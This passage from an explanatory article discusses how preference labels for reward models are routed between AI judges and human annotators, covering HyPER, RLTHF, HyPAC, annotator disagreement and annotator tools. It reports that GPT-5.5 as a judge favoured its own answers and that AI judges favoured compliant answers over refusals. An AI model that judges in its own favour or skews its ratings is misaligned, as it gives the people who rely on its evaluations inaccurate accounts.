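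Uncertainty turns out to be a weak guide too. Ding and colleagues measured label quality on a scale where 100% is perfect. In one of their collections of synthetic personas, AI labels alone scored 81.9%. Replacing a random 20% of them with correct labels raised the score to 85.5%, and replacing the 20% on which the AI was least certain raised it to 86.8%. Their own method reached 90.4% by using three other models to estimate where the AI was probably wrong. It gives each comparison a score:

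s = μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

Here p is the AI's probability that the person prefers the first answer, and μ is the average probability from the other models. If the AI is undecided, p is 0.5 and s is 0.25, whatever the other models predict. If p is 0.9 and μ is 0.2, s is 0.65, so a confident label that the other models contradict is a much better candidate for human review than an undecided one. Models share many of their errors, and the score can miss these. If p and μ are both 0.9, s is only 0.09, even if all the models are wrong.

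Uncertainty and disagreement overlap in some tasks. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, four people judged 50 pairs on which three AI judges had agreed and 50 on which they had split. The people agreed with each other more often on the pairs where the AI judges had agreed. When the people reached a consensus, the AI label matched it 77.4% of the time on those pairs and 57.9% of the time on the others. A split between the AI judges was therefore a useful warning that their label might not match the human consensus, although unanimous AI judges also contradicted that consensus more than a fifth of the time.

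Whether a single AI judge picks a winner is less informative. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked one on 73.8% of MultiPref's disputed pairs and on 73.1% of the pairs where people agreed on a preference. A router using only this signal could not distinguish the two groups.

### When people disagree

Annotators disagreed on about 39% of MultiPref's pairs, mostly over taste, length or unclear prompts. Unclear prompts and formatting each contributed to 20% of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues sorted by hand.

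One example in the paper is a prompt that asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejects physical discipline, while the other lists ways to do it. If 60% of people prefer the first answer, a second annotator would disagree with the first 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), so a single human label depends heavily on which annotator gets the prompt.

Over many similar prompts, labels from different people can show how strong a preference is. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60–40 split gives a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, which is a slight preference. If an AI chooses the same answer every time, training keeps pushing the scores further apart. But RewardBench only checks which answer scores higher, so HyPER's benchmark result doesn't improve when human labels keep the gap small.

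Standard reward models lose much of this information even when they are trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. When Zhang's team trained models this way, they still separated the scores on disputed pairs about as far as on agreed ones. The team then trained a model to predict a mean and a variance for each answer's score. It scored 0.615 at detecting sharply disputed pairs, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.458 for a standard reward model trained on majority labels. Both models predicted preferences about equally accurately. Such a model could tag unlabelled instances that are likely to be disputed, and HyPER could use that tag as a feature.

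The choice of annotators also matters. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) starts from 2,885 MultiPref instances on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The two groups still picked opposite winners on 9.2% of these instances. Across the whole dataset, the two experts who judged an instance disagreed 50.1% of the time. This contradicts an assumption that Jha quotes from the HyPER paper's limitations, that annotators within a group do not vary. Deciding to use a human label therefore still leaves open which person should provide it.

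Some of the disagreement is not legitimate. Cao and colleagues estimated how reliable each MultiPref annotator was and found that most were reliable, but the labels from a sizeable minority deserved less weight. This suggests that some annotators were careless, though the method may also underrate careful annotators with unusual taste.

Another reason human labels might help with prompts of moderate safety concern is that AI judges may favour compliance. In disputed comparisons between an answer that complied and one that refused, Zhang's team found that the AI judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. If GPT-4 had a similar bias when it labelled MultiPref, a reward model trained on its labels would learn to favour compliance even where RewardBench counts a refusal as correct. Human labels could correct that consistent bias even if individual annotators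 were noisy.

Valentina Pyatkin, who co-wrote both HyPER and the work on disagreement, treated disagreement and routing as separate challenges in a 2025 talk, *The Limits of Preferences*. The pet example shows why they are hard to separate. A router can't estimate the value of a human label on a disputed prompt until someone decides whether the reward model should learn the majority view or the split in opinion.

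### Sending people the labels that fit worst

*RLTHF* takes a more direct approach to finding mistakes. GPT-4o labels every instance, and a reward model trains on those labels. The method then calculates a margin for each instance:

Δ = r(answer GPT-4o preferred) − r(other answer)

A large positive margin means the label fits the pattern the reward model has learned from the whole dataset. A negative margin means the reward model scores the other answer higher, even though it was trained on this label. Such a label may be wrong, or the instance may be hard to judge.

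RLTHF finds the margin above which labels strongly fit the patterns in the data, say +2. People then review labels starting at the negative of that margin, −2, and work upwards. RLTHF reverses labels below −2 without human review because they contradict strong patterns. It trains the next reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on AI labels with high margins, leaving out many of the doubtful AI labels in between. It then repeats the process.

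Accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7% of the summarization dataset TL;DR. Each human label produced about 16 times as much improvement as with random selection on HH-RLHF, and about five times as much on TL;DR.

Careful selection explains only part of that advantage. In a test that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, the full method reached 87.7% on HH-RLHF after five rounds. Without repeating human labels and removing doubtful AI labels, it reached 75.8%, almost the same as the 75.7% it reached with no human labels. A few corrections had little effect when AI labels far outnumbered them. The random baseline mixed human and AI labels without these steps, which probably explains some of its deficit. HyPER might also benefit from giving human labels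 more weight.

The 89.6% accuracy also overstates how well the method would match the annotators themselves, because every experiment used an altered version of their labels as the ground truth. The researchers trained a reward model on the original human labels and reversed the ones it disagreed with, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. The altered labels were somewhat better for training. On HH-RLHF, a language model trained on them beat a baseline in 55.7% of comparisons, against 51.0% with the original labels. But the procedure treats a label that doesn't fit the general pattern as a mistake. If most annotators rejected physical discipline for pets, it could reverse the labels of those who didn't.

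### Guaranteeing an error rate

HyPAC, from Zeng and colleagues, routes by uncertainty and uses two thresholds. A fast language model labels the inputs with the lowest uncertainty, a slower reasoning model takes the middle range, and people label the rest. To set the thresholds, the method collects correct labels for a calibration sample and calculates a cautious upper estimate of the error rate for many pairs of thresholds. It keeps the cheapest pair whose estimate stays within a chosen tolerance ε. The guarantee is:

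P(error rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

With ε and α both set to 0.05, the chosen thresholds have at least a 95% chance of keeping the error rate at or below 5%. The guarantee applies to new inputs of the same kind as the calibration sample. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the error averaged 4.0%, and the method cost 78.5% less than having people label everything. If the measure of uncertainty is poor, the method becomes more expensive, but the guarantee still holds.

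Zeng's team tested HyPAC on mathematics, general knowledge, logic and coding, where answers, unlike preferences, can be right or wrong. HyPAC treats the human label as the truth, and RLTHF measures success against reference labels it assumes are correct, whereas HyPER does neither.

If 60% of people prefer one answer to a disputed prompt like the pet example, an AI that always chooses it will still contradict 40% of human labels. Under HyPAC's assumption, those disagreements count as errors. With many such prompts and a tolerance of 5%, HyPAC would have to send most of them to people, which would be expensive. Its error rate would then be low by definition, but the guarantee would cover only agreement with the annotators who happened to answer, and the next person asked would often choose differently.

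### Different kinds of human label

All these methods treat human labels alike, but Liu and colleagues found that results differed greatly depending on how people work. While developing Skywork-Reward-V2, they compared ways of checking preference pairs added to a starting dataset. The reward model's average benchmark score rose by 2.3 points with human checking, compared with 0.1 points, which may be chance, when language models alone did the checking.

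In a separate test, the same annotators worked under three conditions, each with a different but similar set of pairs. The reward model started at 71.0.

| What annotators had | Reward model score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes and guidance for each pair | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines and AI tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The notes included the type of task, how controversial it was, and what a good answer should contain. Under the full protocol, annotators had to use a search engine for factual questions and have a language model run code to see whether it worked. They could consult AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves.

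Before the test, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 for unaided annotators could easily come from the choice of pairs. The gain of 3.2 is much too large to be explained by the choice of pairs. Both experiments covered only the first of eight rounds of data collection, and the benefits might be smaller or larger in later rounds.

These results complicate Miranda's explanation for the most complex prompts. People may do badly on them because they lack time or a way to check facts, and better tools could make a human label worthwhile. In the invented table, increasing human accuracy on very complex prompts from 60% to 80% would raise the gain from zero to 20 points, the largest in the table. However, annotators who rely on AI assistants may pick up some of the assistants' mistakes, which would make their labels less useful as an independent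 check.

Human labels can also improve AI labels. Liu's team gained another 0.9 points by adding similar human-labelled examples to the language model's prompt. One careful human label can therefore help the AI label many other instances, a benefit HyPER's counts don't include.

A router could choose among four sources, for example an AI alone, an AI with human examples, an unaided person and a person with tools. For each feature, HyPER's regression would then need separate counts for three of the four sources. With 10 features, that makes 30 counts and raises the number of coefficients from 66 to 496. Every training instance would also need labels from all four sources. It might be more practical to settle the working conditions first and then fit HyPER to the best affordable kind of human label.

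### Judges newer than GPT-4

HyPER's trend may not hold for AI labels from a stronger model than GPT-4. Suppose a newer model labels 88% of moderately complex prompts correctly instead of 75%. In the invented table, switching to human labels would then lower accuracy by three points instead of raising it by ten. The studies below give some idea of how newer AI judges compare with people, though they don't refit HyPER.

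Several papers find that AI judges still don't match human judgment. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), four judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, agreed with two human evaluators less than the evaluators agreed with each other. The people compared pairs of answers while the judges mostly scored answers one at a time, which may explain some of the gap. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) avoids this problem by giving judges and specialists the same comparisons. The judges generally agreed with the specialists on the best system but not on the order of the others. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.47, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.27 and GPT-5.5 scored −0.20. GPT-5.5 scored low partly because it favoured its own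 answers.

In some studies, however, AI judges have appeared to agree with people more than people agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared research reports written by AI. An AI judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The comparison covered only ten pairs of reports, and the plausible range for the 68% figure is 54% to 80%. In *EuroExec* (2026), which tests business decisions, DeepSeek v4-Pro's scores also correlated with people's more strongly than people's scores did with each other. The researchers consider this misleading because the model rated the best answers too high and the worst too low, which strengthened the correlation, and it missed the diversity of human opinion.

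Jha's study is the closest to HyPER because it also uses MultiPref. Three open models from the Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 families agreed with crowdworkers 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with experts. They also reversed their preference on 24–45% of instances when Jha swapped the order of the answers. Recent AI judges can therefore still be unreliable, but this result may not extend to the leading models, which are much larger.

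The advice on complexity is probably more likely to be out of date, because newer models are better at checking an answer against a list of requirements. That improvement helps less with the pet prompt, where people want different things. A better model might predict the majority's choice more accurately, but a single label would still not record the minority's.

As a first check, a team could relabel MultiPref with a current model, for about $100 at most, and see where the new labels differ from GPT-4's. If most of the differences were on moderately complex prompts, the team would have good reason to refit the PPM before paying people to label more of those prompts.
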